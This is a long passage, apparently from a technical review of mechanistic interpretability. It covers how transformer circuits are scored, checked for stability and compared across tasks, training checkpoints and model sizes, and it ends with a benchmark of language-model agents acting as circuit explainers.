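The score also depends on whether we average over prompts before or after computing percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so the circuit scores 100% if we average first. If we instead compute a percentage for each prompt, we get 75% and 300%, which average 188%. Wang and colleagues averaged first, and the other order gives the IOI circuit substantially higher scores.

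Scores for single prompts vary enormously. Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, and concluded that the IOI circuit is faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces most of the extreme values to near-zero divisors, which Wu and Barez's bounded score is meant to avoid. On prompts with a small divisor, the gap between circuit and model before division tends to be smaller than on other prompts. An extreme percentage on one prompt is therefore weak evidence against a circuit.

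Whether a group of components seems to matter can depend on the value used to replace their activations. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 MLP neurons in Alibaba's Qwen3-0.6B for their effect on multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect. Their activations were nearly the same on every question, so zeroing them removed a constant that the model relies on, and there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. The comparison with random neurons, a common control, would not have revealed this.

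A looser test can also make a circuit look better than it is. Many studies keep all the outgoing edges of every node in the circuit, including edges that the search rejected. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports that this raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over an edge-level test, which keeps only the selected edges. For the IOI circuit, however, the edge-level test gave the higher score, so neither test is always stricter.

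### Why there is no best circuit in general

ACDC's failure on compiled transformers shows why the choice of ablation matters. In the transformer that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, an edge from the input to an attention head carries only the tokens' positions. The best circuit omits this edge when ablation uses corrupted activations, which leave the positions unchanged, but must include it under zero ablation, which removes them.

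Conmy and colleagues searched for circuits using corrupted activations but scored the results against the zero-ablation circuit, which is a different target. When Miller and colleagues instead scored against the correct circuit for corrupted activations, ACDC and two older methods all recovered it perfectly.

Under zero ablation, an IOI circuit must include whatever tells the model that a name should come next, whereas mean ablation leaves that information in place. Miller and colleagues say that a circuit defined by edges should be tested on edges, and one defined at certain positions should be tested at those positions, but that otherwise there is often no clearly correct method. The choice of ablation method can even reverse the ranking of search algorithms, which is why Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*,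 built several checks into their software, CircuitKIT, instead of a single score.

### Rerunning the search

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts. They measured the effect of every edge in GPT-2 small by exact patching on many prompts, and the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often close to half its mean. When they estimated the effects with EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. An edge's average score therefore depends a good deal on which prompts are sampled.

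The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of edges that appear in at least one of them. Two 100-edge circuits that share 72 edges have an index of 72/128, or 0.56. The next table gives averages for EAP-IG circuits in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the model give different answers.

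| What changes between searches | Average Jaccard index | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap samples of the same prompts | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| New datasets for the same task | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Bootstrap samples give less stable circuits than new prompts do, likely in part because a bootstrap sample contains only about 63% of the original prompts, some of them repeated, and so holds less information than a fresh dataset of the same size. The errors in the last row are not comparable with the others because Méloux and colleagues did not paraphrase the prompts for subject-verb agreement, one of the tasks with the highest errors.

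The settings affected the circuits more than the data did. On the year task in the instruction-tuned Llama, one EAP-IG circuit had 28 edges. Combining scores by median instead of sum, and ablating with corrupted activations instead of means, gave a circuit with 10 edges. The two circuits shared three edges, a Jaccard index of 0.086, but had almost the same error, 0.19 and 0.20.

These circuits are tiny, which exaggerates the instability. On IOI, the same model's circuits had between 3 and 12 edges, so one borderline edge changes their overlap a lot. They also disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts, so few researchers would have trusted them anyway. Seth and colleagues, by contrast, describe circuits from the EAP family as highly stable across resamples. CircuitKIT scores whole nodes or neurons, and rankings of a few hundred nodes may well be steadier than rankings of thousands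 of edges.

Some of the noise comes from the scoring formula. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient along the path, as if the activation moved at a constant rate. Wu and colleagues propose CEAP, which multiplies the gradient at each step by the change that happens in that step:

CEAP score = Σ g_k · (a_(k+1) − a_k)

Here a_k is the activation and g_k the gradient at step k, and the sum runs from k = 0 to K − 1. Suppose an activation stays at 0 in the first of two steps and rises to 1 in the second, with gradients of 3 and 1. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 1 × 2 = 2. CEAP gives 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, because the activation did not change while the gradient was 3.

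Wu and colleagues proved that when the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP always gives the larger score to the branch whose patching matters more, while integrated gradients does not always do so. They ran CEAP and EAP-IG on four samples of 1,000 prompts per task, in GPT-2 and Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP's circuits overlapped with each other about as much as EAP-IG's or more, and were similarly faithful. Nikankin and colleagues instead use bootstrap samples to filter out edges with unstable scores.

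### Several circuits for one behaviour

Better estimates and more prompts can reduce noise, but they cannot identify a single circuit if several are equally good. To see how often this happens, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks small enough to check every candidate circuit. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran each possible subgraph on its own, and 85 gave the right answer every time. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistent with their activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in all.

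The median number of explanations rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per hidden layer to 910,000 in those with five, and no network had exactly one. A larger network, trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones, had 3,209 valid circuits in its last layers alone.

One reply to this argument is that an explanation may not need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues point out that an explanation can be useful if it predicts what the model does and lets people control it, and that classical mechanics has two formulations that posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. This defence is reasonable if the goal is to switch off a behaviour, but it helps less if the goal is to learn which algorithm the model runs, since the competing explanations of the XOR network contain different algorithms.

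Others would use stricter criteria. The 85 circuits were judged only on their final answers, and they vary in size, so some may be smaller ones with unnecessary parts added. But preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all the model's internal states and to justify each component it leaves out.

Another objection is that the networks were tiny and most of them learned only one function. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several functions at once, the number of explanations fell as they added functions, up to four. A language model has to do far more with its weights, which might leave less room for alternative explanations. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models has to show that it does.

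Yavuz's experiments suggest that separate sets of neurons in a model can have the same effect on its answer. He used questions that need an intermediate step, such as identifying Simba as the main character of *The Lion King* before reaching the answer "Scar". For each question, he picked 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the simpler question about the main character. In three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, this made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while replacing the activations of 12 random neurons never did. He then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference alone. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was unsure and in 4 of the other 13, although Yavuz chose the dividing line after seeing some of the results.

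Circuits with different edges may still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, which compared copying circuits found with tokens from different frequency bands, edges that appeared only in the circuits for one band also improved performance in the other bands, and swapping internal activations between bands did no harm. As a check, the same tests were run on small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and they did detect the difference. However, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports that its own alternative circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Equivalence between two circuits therefore has to be tested each time, by running each on the other's prompts.

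### New wordings, new words and new questions

Researchers often average scores over several sentence templates and treat the result as the circuit for the task. Wu and colleagues instead found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits within a group overlapped substantially, but circuits from different groups shared almost no edges. Circuits also depended on the template for IOI and the year task, and in Pythia-160M.

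The index of 0.80 for paraphrased prompts may not contradict this, because Méloux and colleagues compared circuits built from whole datasets, and averaging over many prompts can hide differences between the circuits for individual prompts. Circuits usually transferred in only one direction between the task variants that Rai and colleagues compared.

Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because no one can list every way of phrasing the task. In one of their examples, patching a circuit found on one sentence was meant to encourage plural verbs, but it encouraged singular verbs on another sentence. Their evidence covers small models and simple grammatical tasks, so "unattainable" is a strong word, but the evidence is a good reason to test each template separately. This dependence on prompts also led Zhang and colleagues to search with paraphrases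 instead of corrupted prompts.

Training a model so that most of its weights are zero makes its circuits smaller. Wu and colleagues tested whether it also merges the circuits for different templates. As sparsity increased, the circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did the circuits for unrelated tasks. The sparser models may have been reusing the same few components across tasks.

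The copying circuits held up across token frequency bands when only the words changed, though searches with rare tokens returned larger circuits. Changing the question itself is a harder test. The neuron groups that Yavuz selected kept their effect when he rephrased the original question, but had much less effect on other questions of the same type.

### The worst prompts

A circuit can match the model well on average and still fail completely on a small share of prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for such prompts for three circuits found by hand. For each task, it paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones and computed the KL divergence between the model's output and the circuit's for all million pairs. The two prompts in a pair can differ in everything the template allows, including the place and the object in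 an IOI sentence. The paper repeated the test with a million pairs matched as in the original datasets, where mainly the relevant names or digits differ.

| Circuit | Free pairs: mean | Free pairs: worst | Matched pairs: mean | Matched pairs: 99th percentile | Matched pairs: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
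| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The circuit for the year task (Greater-Than) held up best. Even on its ten worst free pairs, its top answer matched the model's. In those pairs, the clean year, such as 1694, allowed few valid endings, while the corrupted year ended in 01 and allowed almost any, so a large divergence is unsurprising.

The IOI circuit failed on ordinary sentences. Given "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to", the model predicts "Tiffany", but the circuit predicts "them" when run with corrupted activations from a sentence about Samuel, Adam and Daniel. With matched pairs, the circuit often repeats the giver's name. Many of the worst sentences mention a kiss or a necklace, which led uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso to suggest that components outside the circuit become active in romantic contexts. Their breakdown by object supports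 the pattern but not the explanation. Four of the ten worst free pairs involve a basketball.

For docstrings, seven of the ten worst free pairs shared one corrupted prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". The circuit usually predicted "file" although the clean prompt did not contain it, so the answer came from the replacement activations. Free pairs in general have this problem because they change information that the circuit was never meant to track, and the mean divergence for IOI falls almost ninefold when the pairs match. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso reply that changing the place and the object should do no harm, because the published explanation of the IOI circuit gives them no role.

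They also calculated how many prompts such a test needs. With 1,049 independent pairs, the sample's 99.5th percentile is an upper bound on the true 99th percentile with 95% probability, but no such sample can bound the worst case.

### What a certificate guarantees

Two methods from 2026 offer proofs in place of samples, and they prove different things.

Hadad and colleagues use a neural-network verifier, a program that computes provable bounds on a network's output, to check whether a circuit matches its model over a continuous range of inputs. They join the model and the circuit into one network with a shared input. If verification succeeds, the circuit's output is guaranteed to stay within a chosen distance of the model's for every input in a small region around each test input. A second version of the check covers a range of replacement activations instead of a range of inputs. Circuits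 found by ordinary sampling could lose their faithfulness after tiny changes to the input.

The experiments used standard vision models from the verification literature, not language models. A small region around an image contains other plausible images, but almost nothing close to a sentence's token vectors corresponds to text. Even if verifiers could handle a large transformer, the guarantee would provide little information about rephrased prompts.

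Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, certify the search instead. Their guarantee is that a component's place in or out of the circuit will not change if someone adds, removes or replaces up to r prompts in the dataset. The method works with any search algorithm:

1. Make many reduced datasets, deleting each prompt with probability p.
2. Run the search on each one.
3. Include a component if more than a share τ of the runs select it, and exclude it if more than τ reject it. Otherwise make no decision, which in practice leaves it out.

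The number of edits it can tolerate is

r = log(1.5 − τ) / log(p), rounded down

With p = 0.9 and τ = 0.95, r is 5. An edited prompt can affect a run only if the run keeps it. The chance that a run keeps none of five edited prompts is 0.9⁵ = 0.59, so the edits can change the outcome of at most 41% of runs. If more than 95% of runs selected a component, a majority would still select it after the edits. With p = 0.5, the same threshold tolerates no edits, so a useful guarantee requires running each search on only a small part of the data.

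Anani and colleagues applied this to EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, on IOI, a harder version of IOI and the year task. The certified circuits had up to 80% fewer edges than ordinary ones and were at least as accurate. In image classifiers, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images. But the certificate covers only stability, so if a search makes the same mistake on every subsample, the mistake is certified too. The certificate also doesn't cover a change of template, which would make far more than five edits.

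### A checklist

These reruns cover most of the problems above:

- Repeat the search on at least 100 bootstrap samples, and report the average Jaccard index with its spread. Méloux and colleagues tentatively propose 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.
- Repeat it with a different estimator, a different way of combining scores and a different corrupted prompt.
- Test the finished circuit with both corrupted and average activations, keeping only the edges it contains, and state the order of averaging.
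- Test it on templates, names and sentence lengths that the search did not use, and report each template separately.
- Report the median and the 99th percentile of the KL divergence as well as the mean, and read the ten worst prompts.

A circuit is probably fragile if:

- it appears only at one setting of the search
- its faithfulness moves above 100% or below zero when the replacement value changes
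- it needs edges that the search rejected in order to perform well
- zeroing its components does damage, but giving them values from other prompts of the same task does not

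## Comparing circuits across tasks, training checkpoints and model sizes

If a model used a different circuit for every task, a complete collection of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself, as Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) point out in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*. Circuit research would be more useful if the same components did similar work in many tasks, or if a circuit found in a small model also described larger ones. Testing either idea requires a way to compare circuits.

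### Overlap and cross-task faithfulness

The simplest comparison is overlap, the Jaccard index of the two circuits' nodes or edges, which many papers call intersection over union.

Cross-task faithfulness measures how well a circuit found for one task performs another. The researcher runs task B's circuit on task A's prompts, while every edge outside the circuit carries activations from A's corrupted prompts. The score is often divided by that of A's own circuit, so 1 means that both circuits perform task A equally well.

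Hanna and colleagues, who introduced EAP-IG, compared the two measures on nine tasks in GPT-2 small. They added three tasks to their original six: choosing a larger number in a price range, doing the same in a number sequence, and naming a country's capital. For each task, they used the smallest circuit with faithfulness of at least 0.85.

Node overlap was about 0.25 or more for every pair of circuits, while edge overlap was often between 0.05 and 0.15. Chance alone can produce a difference like this. Two random selections of half the nodes overlap by about 0.33, but two random selections of 2% of the edges overlap by only about 0.01. Overlap scores are therefore hard to interpret without the circuit sizes.

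The circuits for hypernymy (naming the category a thing belongs to) and for naming a country from its capital had a node overlap of 0.58. The hypernymy circuit scored 0.61 on the country task, but the country circuit scored only 0.2 on hypernymy. One likely reason is that the hypernymy circuit was much larger. If a circuit of 58 nodes lay entirely inside one of 100, their overlap would be 0.58, but the smaller circuit would lack 42 of the larger one's nodes, while the larger would lack none of the smaller's. Overlap doesn't capture this difference because it is the same in both directions.

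Overlap counts every edge equally, although a single missing edge can ruin a circuit. Across all task pairs, cross-task faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86 with node overlap and 0.83 with edge overlap. Hanna and colleagues still warn against using overlap as a substitute for measuring faithfulness, because moderate overlap predicts faithfulness poorly.

### One circuit, two tasks

Merullo and colleagues compared IOI with a coloured objects task in GPT-2 medium, the next size up from GPT-2 small. Each prompt in the coloured objects task gives one solved example, then lists three objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them.

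Path patching showed that the model solves the IOI and colour tasks in a similar way. Some heads detect a repeated word, and mover heads later copy an answer from the prompt. The circuits differ in how the movers find the right word. In IOI, inhibition heads reduce the movers' attention to the repeated name. In the colour task, the movers use information from other heads about which object the question refers to. Of the 32 heads in at least one circuit, 25 were in both, an overlap of 78%. The three inhibition heads and a negative mover head were only in the IOI circuit.

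GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours, but it was right only 49.6% of the time. The inhibition heads were active but spread their attention over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues forced these heads and the negative mover head to attend equally to the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7%, with no new mistakes. Changing only the inhibition heads raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the mover heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the IOI circuit.

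This is good evidence that the link between inhibition heads and mover heads works for colours as well as names. The method is not a practical way to improve the model, because the experimenter has to know which answers are wrong.

Circuits for other tasks overlapped less with the IOI circuit. Only three of the 18 components in the circuit for the year task were also in the IOI circuit. The circuit for naming a capital shared four of its 16 components with both the IOI and colour task circuits, and all four were mover heads.

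### Components that recur in every task

High overlap between two tasks' circuits could mean that the model uses the same algorithm for both, or that it needs the shared components for almost everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani tried to distinguish these explanations using five models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters and six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and easy and hard science questions.

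For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they kept the 10% of nodes with the highest scores. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes that appeared for at least half of the prompts. They then measured two properties:

- Reuse is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit. If a prompt's circuit has 24 nodes and 21 of them are in the task's circuit, its reuse is 87.5%.
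- The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average loss when the circuits of the other five tasks are removed one at a time.

They removed circuits by setting activations to zero, and ran everything with both EAP-IG and the relevance method RelP.

| Circuit | Median reuse | Specificity gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 |
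| Heads and MLP blocks, RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 |
| MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 |
| MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across prompts, but removing another task's circuit hurt a task almost as much as removing that task's own circuit. Under EAP-IG, removing these circuits hurt most tasks much more than removing an equal number of random nodes of the same types, so the components do matter, but to many tasks.

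Neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but few of their neurons recurred from prompt to prompt. Reuse was also low for sparse features in Gemma-2-2B, averaging 17.3% compared with 9.4% for neurons. The features were about as task-specific as neurons, and their circuits were about a tenth the size of the neuron circuits.

The circuits differed more between methods than between tasks. For heads and MLP blocks, overlap averaged 0.23 between the EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, and 0.56 between the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks. Comparisons between tasks therefore have to use a single method, and some of the overlap will reflect what that method tends to select.

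### Why unrelated tasks share components

MLP blocks account for much of the overlap between tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components were in the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. Li and Subramani suggest that these blocks do general processing that every task needs, such as turning tokens into useful representations. The other three components were attention heads, one of which attended mostly to the start-of-text token, a common pattern that has little to do with any particular task.

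Circuit size increased the overlap between circuits for different tasks in Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads and 26 MLP blocks. Each circuit contained a tenth of the model's nodes, or 24, and almost all of the nodes EAP-IG selected were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 22, so these circuits were bound to look alike. But this cannot fully explain the small specificity gap, which also appeared in the Llama and Qwen models, whose circuits contained mostly heads.

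Another possible cause is that whole components are too coarse. An MLP block has thousands of neurons, and two tasks may use different ones. Neuron circuits for different tasks barely overlapped, except for the two sets of science questions, which supports this explanation. But finer units do not simply solve the problem. On IOI in Gemma-2-2B, removing the features that recurred across prompts left accuracy at 100%, but removing each prompt's own top features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary from prompt to prompt.

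The overlap may also occur because the model reuses one general operation on different content, as it does with the mover heads in GPT-2 medium. Removing components cannot confirm this, because removing a component can hurt performance on both tasks even if it serves a different purpose in each. Interventions like the one on the inhibition heads are more informative because they test whether a component affects later components in the same way in both tasks.

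Li and Subramani also removed the shared and unshared parts of the circuits separately. On every task except addition, the shared part mattered most, and the parts found in only one task's circuit were not clearly specific to that task. For addition, removing the unshared part reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. The main results also held when they replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

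### Edge circuits look more separate

Studies that compare edges find much less sharing. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) compares circuits for ten tasks in five models. Five tasks test the form of language, such as grammar and word meaning, and five test its uses, such as reasoning or recalling facts. The circuits overlapped little, even among the five tasks about form. But they transferred better within each group than between groups, so the tasks about form may still share some mechanisms.

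Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, varied the wording and the task separately in five models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used EAP-IG and kept 2.5% of the edges. Calculating "2 * 1 + 3" and "two times one plus three" produced similar circuits, although the inputs share no symbols. Calculating an expression and spelling out the same expression in words produced different circuits. The circuits therefore depended more on the task than on the symbols in the input.

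Another experiment tested whether the model uses the same circuit to work out the structure of a sentence and of a sum. In one task, the model must identify which part of "6 + 2 * 5" to calculate first. In the other, it must identify the main word of the innermost phrase in a short sentence. Neither circuit could do the other's task.

Circuit size affected some of these results. In Llama-3.1-8B, the circuit for spelling out an expression kept 2.5% of the edges and could also calculate the expression reasonably well, which suggests that spelling needed fewer edges. When Kisako and colleagues instead kept only enough edges in Qwen3-8B to reach a faithfulness of 0.85, the spelling circuits transferred less well to other tasks.

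These results are compatible with those of Li and Subramani because two circuits can use different edges between the same nodes, and removing a node cuts all its edges at once. Comparing edges is therefore the better way to see how two tasks differ, but switching off whole components is likely to affect other tasks. Kisako and colleagues add that low edge overlap does not prove that two tasks are independent, since a few shared edges may account for much of the performance on both.

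### Training and fine-tuning

Most circuit studies look only at a finished model. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) follows circuits through training in the Pythia models, which come in several sizes with 154 saved checkpoints each. It uses EAP-IG to find circuits for four simple tasks in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters.

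The relevant heads appeared at similar points in training regardless of model size. Induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence, appeared soon after 2 billion tokens in most models, and name movers appeared between 2 and 8 billion. Each model was trained on 300 billion tokens.

Individual heads changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 began to act as a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Near the end of training, head 11.0 replaced head 5.9 in promoting the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The model's performance stayed about the same.

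To check whether the IOI algorithm persisted through these changes, Tigges and colleagues measured its main steps at many checkpoints. For each step, they divided the effect of ablating the expected type of head by the effect of ablating every component that could influence that step. The ratios stayed fairly stable and were generally above 50%, or above 70% for the heads that write the answer. The same kinds of heads therefore accounted for most of the effect throughout, although other components may have contributed almost half at some steps.

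Li and Subramani found that reuse was less stable in OLMo-2-1B, a model trained on about 4 trillion tokens. They used a stricter rule that counted a component as reused only if it appeared for at least 95% of a task's prompts. Reuse was highest in the first 32 billion tokens, at 44% to 67% depending on the task, and fell mostly between 76 billion and 399 billion tokens. For most of the remaining training, it was between 0% and 26%.

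Tigges and colleagues asked whether the same kinds of heads solve a task at different checkpoints, whereas Li and Subramani asked whether one checkpoint uses the same components for every prompt. The early peak is hard to interpret because OLMo-2-1B was close to chance on several of the tasks for most of its training. Components that recur across prompts when the model cannot do the task may only be doing general processing.

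Fine-tuning that teaches a model something new can change a circuit more than further pretraining does. Earlier studies mostly used tasks that the model could already do, and found that fine-tuning mainly strengthened existing mechanisms. In *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) chose five kinds of mathematical problem that Pythia-1.4B did badly on before fine-tuning, and ran EAP-IG at successive checkpoints. The nodes stayed largely the same, but on the three tasks they highlight, the rate of change was two to three times higher for edges than for nodes.

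Edges changed more than nodes partly because a node counts as unchanged if it keeps any of its edges. Some edges would probably have changed even without fine-tuning, because EAP-IG circuits vary when the prompts are resampled. But the number of changes fell as the model's accuracy levelled off, which this variation alone would not explain.

### What carries over to a larger model

The kinds of heads and the order of the steps carry over best. Merullo and colleagues found every type of head from the IOI circuit of GPT-2 small in GPT-2 medium. In the Pythia family, the IOI algorithm was broadly the same from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, although the smallest model did not use heads that directly detect a repeated name.

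However, the same type of head can have different effects in different models. In GPT-2 small, the negative name movers lower the score of the correct name. In GPT-2 medium, the negative mover attends only to the repeated name, which is the wrong answer, and lowers its score. This helps the model, and the head was the most important one for the logit difference. The corresponding heads in the Pythia models also help.

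Overlap between tasks does not reliably carry over to larger models either. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effects on the output in each of two tasks, IOI and the colour task. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 large and none in GPT-2 XL, but many of the heads in both models were still movers. The researchers suggest that a larger model has more routes for doing the same work. They examined only this last step of the circuits in these two models.

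*Weight Patching* (2026) reports a similar pattern for six instruction-following tasks in Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. The tasks followed the same overall sequence of stages but shared few of their most important heads and neurons.

Larger models also tend to have larger circuits. In the Pythia models, the correlation between model size and the number of nodes in the circuit was between 0.6 and 0.9, depending on the task. A circuit size that works in a small model may therefore be too small for a larger one. The circuits of larger models changed less between training checkpoints.

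Relationships between tasks are moderately similar across models. For each model, Kisako and colleagues grouped their ten tasks by how well each task's circuit worked on the other tasks. The average agreement between two models' groupings was between 0.45 and 0.63, depending on the number of groups, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical grouping.

A circuit from a small model is a good source of hypotheses about a larger one, for example that some heads copy names and other heads steer the copying heads. The researcher still has to find the heads, edges and circuit size again, and check whether each type of head helps or hurts. This advice is based on four easy tasks. Beyond a modest size, the Pythia models did about as well as one another on all four, so the larger ones had little need for a different algorithm. Tigges and colleagues expect that harder tasks, which small models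 cannot do at all, may show different trends.

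## From a subgraph to an explanation or an edit

A circuit search returns a list of edges, which for IOI might include one from head 8.6 to the query input of head 9.9. This edge shows that 9.9 depends on 8.6, but not what 8.6 sends or what 9.9 does with it. The model might output the name that occurs only once, or it might output whichever name doesn't come just before "gave". Both rules give the same answer on every standard IOI prompt, so the edges alone don't show which one the model uses. Explaining the behaviour requires working out the role of each component, and removing it requires knowing what else those components do.

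### Giving the IOI heads their roles

Wang and colleagues first looked at where the heads attend. From the final token, the name movers put an average of 0.59 of their attention on "Mary". This suggested that they copy the name, but attention doesn't show what a head writes.

They then measured each head's effect on the output scores. The model scores each token by comparing the residual stream with a fixed vector for that token, so the dot product of a head's output with the vector for "Mary" shows roughly how much the head raises that score. The more a name mover attended to a name, the more it raised the name's score, with a correlation above 0.81. To check that the heads copy names in general, Wang and colleagues simulated each head attending entirely to one name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases for each name mover, compared with less than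 20% for an average head. The negative name movers scored 98% on the same test when the sign of their output was reversed.

Wang and colleagues found the S-inhibition heads by tracing the name movers' queries, because the keys and values looked uninformative. The values seemed only to copy names, and "Mary" comes too early in the sentence for its key to contain information about which name will be repeated.

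Patching alone does not show whether an S-inhibition head signals "John is repeated" or "the second name is repeated". Swapping "Mary" and "John" throughout the prompt can distinguish the two, because the repeated name changes but still comes second. The head's behavior would stay the same if it signals only the position, but change if it signals the name.

A stricter test replaces an intermediate variable in the proposed algorithm with its value from another input. For IOI, the experimenter could take the S-inhibition heads' outputs from a sentence ending "Mary gave an apple to" and insert them into the run on a sentence ending "John gave an apple to". If these heads encode which name is repeated, the model should now answer "John".

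*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler case, a small transformer that reports what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For "c x a", the right outputs are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. Suppose an MLP block marks which tokens are "x". If the experimenter replaces the block's activation at "c" with the one it normally has at an "x", the outputs should become 1, 1 and 2/3. This swap tests whether the block represents which tokens are "x", while ablating the block would show only that it matters.

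Software can compute attention patterns, output scores and patches for every head, but people usually still propose each head's role, choose prompts that could disprove it, and decide which heads belong in the same class. Their labels can be debatable. Tigges and colleagues described head 2.6 in Pythia-160M as a previous-token head, one that attends to the token just before. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) checked this on 150 ordinary texts in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* and found that the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time.

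### Agents as circuit explainers

Language model agents, which plan experiments and run their own code, could take over some of this work. To measure how well, Khan and colleagues built a benchmark from 84 InterpBench transformers, whose circuits are known from the programs they were trained to follow. The circuits have 163 components in total. They left out the two IOI models because an agent might remember the published answer.

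The agent receives the circuit and five examples of the model's inputs and outputs. It must work out the task, give each component one of five role tags, such as "indicator" for a component that detects a property, and describe each component's role in words. The system, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis, and writes an experiment to test it. If the experiment refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to three times per component.

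The table gives the scores for four models current in the first half of 2026. Two language models judged the descriptions, and the lower of their scores counted.

| Model | Correct role tags | Quality of role descriptions | Correct task descriptions | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
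| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The tag scores look better than they are, because 72 of the 163 components are tagged "mapper", so an agent that always gave this answer would score 0.44. The descriptions are a harder test, and even the best model earned less than 60% of the possible points.

Most failures came after the models had proposed a hypothesis. In a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models almost always proposed hypotheses that their observations supported, but their experiments often tested only part of the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Without the testing stage, its task accuracy fell only from 0.63 to 0.60, so most of its correct answers did not depend on a successful experiment.

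An agent can also describe a circuit correctly without investigating it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed steps. It identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model, but it intervened on the network in only 15 cases. In four cases, it guessed the task from the examples without loading the network.

Khan and colleagues also tested three of the models on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. Human raters accepted eight of Claude Sonnet 4.6's descriptions as fully correct, six of GPT-5.4's, and only one of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, although Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark. On the Llama circuit, Gemini often mistook components whose activity only correlated with the answer for causes of it.

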